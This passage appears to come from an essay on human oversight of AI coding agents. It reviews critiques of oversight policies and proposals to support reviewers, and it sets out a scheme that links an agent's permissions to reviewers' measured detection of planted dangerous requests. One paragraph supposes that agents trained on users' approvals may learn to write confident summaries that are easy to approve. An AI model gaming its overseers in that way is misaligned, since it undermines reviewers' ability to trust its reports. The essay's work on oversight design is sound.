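The objection is a better reason to redesign the handover than to bring back constant prompts. The software could pause the agent, list the blocked actions with the reasons, and wait for a new instruction from the user or a qualified colleague, instead of showing an ordinary approval request. To test whether lost practice matters, researchers could randomly assign programmers to use manual approval or the classifier for several months. They would then stage the same handover for everyone, with a dangerous command that could not run, and compare how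 many in each group refused it.

### Whether to rely on reviewers at all

If the remedies are this uncertain, it may be a mistake to rely on human oversight. "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022) surveys 41 policies. Its author, Ben Green, argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies therefore do harm. They make flawed algorithms seem acceptable, because a human is supposedly there to catch the mistakes, and they make it easier for agencies and suppliers to avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

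Before a government agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the decision. Gaube and colleagues favour well-designed oversight but, citing Green, acknowledge that it may not be humanly possible in some situations.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that overseers are struggling, but conclude that developers and employers should give them much more support. They argue that testing before release can't cover everything a flexible agent might do, so someone has to judge its actions while it works. At present, users do nearly all of this work.

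Their proposals include most of the measures above and some changes to the reviewer's role. For example, the person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from its approval. That would rule out the usual arrangement, in which a programmer approves the actions of an agent doing the programmer's own job. They also point out that breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits can work even when reviewers don't notice their own decline.

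They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. They also worry that careless approvals could make later agents harder to oversee. If developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve.

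Mitchell and colleagues argue persuasively for trying to help reviewers, but they don't show that the help will be enough. They did not test their proposals, and several of the trials above found small benefits or none. They also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start working towards the score instead of doing the job well.

Green's demand for evidence is compatible with the proposals by Mitchell and colleagues. An organisation could support its reviewers, measure how many errors they catch, and let an agent take only the risks that the results justify.

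### Tying the agent's limits to the reviewer's results

Suppose a company wants each reviewer to catch at least 80% of a coding agent's dangerous requests while refusing no more than 10% of acceptable ones. To test this, it plants dangerous requests among the real ones and makes sure that approving them has no effect. It also includes acceptable requests that look suspicious. The planted dangerous requests cover several kinds of danger, because a reviewer who is good at catching dangerous deletions may still miss a data leak.

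The company sets the agent's limits according to the latest result:

| Reviewer's detection rate | What the agent may do with this reviewer's approval |
|---|---|
| 80% or more | Take reversible and irreversible actions, including on live systems |
| 60% to 79% | Take reversible actions only; irreversible ones wait for another qualified reviewer |
| Below 60%, or no recent test | Work on a backed-up copy only; everything else waits |

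In the first test, a reviewer catches 88 of 100 dangerous requests and refuses 8 of 100 acceptable ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.6. A year later she catches 70 and again refuses 8 acceptable ones. Her d′ is now about 1.9, and the agent can no longer take irreversible actions on her approval alone.

The minimum applies to the detection rate because a reviewer who has become readier to approve can miss many dangerous requests without any change in d′. The company uses d′ to look for the cause, but even 200 test cases don't measure it very precisely. According to Gan and Gan, 100 bad cases and 100 good ones leave a standard error of about 0.25 in d′ for a typical reviewer in their model, so the standard error of the difference between two such tests is about 0.35. This reviewer's d′ fell by 0.65, a little less than twice that, so she may have lost some ability to tell good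 requests from bad ones. Her detection rate fell by 18 percentage points, about three times the standard error for that difference. The company can therefore be fairly confident that she is catching fewer dangerous requests, but much less confident about why. It would make sense to retest her after some rest before paying for months of retraining.

Smaller shortfalls are harder to detect. A reviewer who catches 75% of dangerous requests on average has about a 15% chance of keeping full authority by catching at least 80 in a test of 100.

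With one planted dangerous request each working day, the first test would take about five months, and the reviewer's performance could change before it ended. Planting more would speed this up but might make her unusually suspicious. Combining results from ten reviewers would shorten the test to two weeks, but a good team average could hide one person who misses nearly everything.

Acceptable cases are easier to find, because most real requests are harmless. Gan and Gan calculate that using 400 of them instead of 100 would reduce the standard error of d′ from 0.25 to 0.16. The company would still have to verify that these cases were harmless, or it would count some of the reviewer's correct refusals as mistakes.

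Narrowing the agent's limits could make the reviewer's problem worse, since she would see fewer difficult requests and get less practice. The company could borrow a supervised return from the reactor rules. She would still judge irreversible requests, but a qualified colleague would make the decision. The colleague would need to examine the underlying files independently, since two people who read the same summary often miss the same errors.

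The company would also face pressure to weaken the test, because every request that has to wait delays somebody's work. Managers may be tempted to lower the minimum or plant errors that are easy to spot. Someone who isn't responsible for meeting deadlines should choose the planted errors and set the minimum.

Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole. Some evidence supports planted errors, and the reactor industry already uses practice requirements and supervised returns, but no trial has linked an AI agent's limits to its reviewer's measured performance. The procedure could fail even if each part worked, for example if a backlog of requests led managers to grant blanket exceptions. A trial would randomly assign teams to this procedure or to ordinary approval, then compare how many harmful actions each let through and how much legitimate work each delayed.
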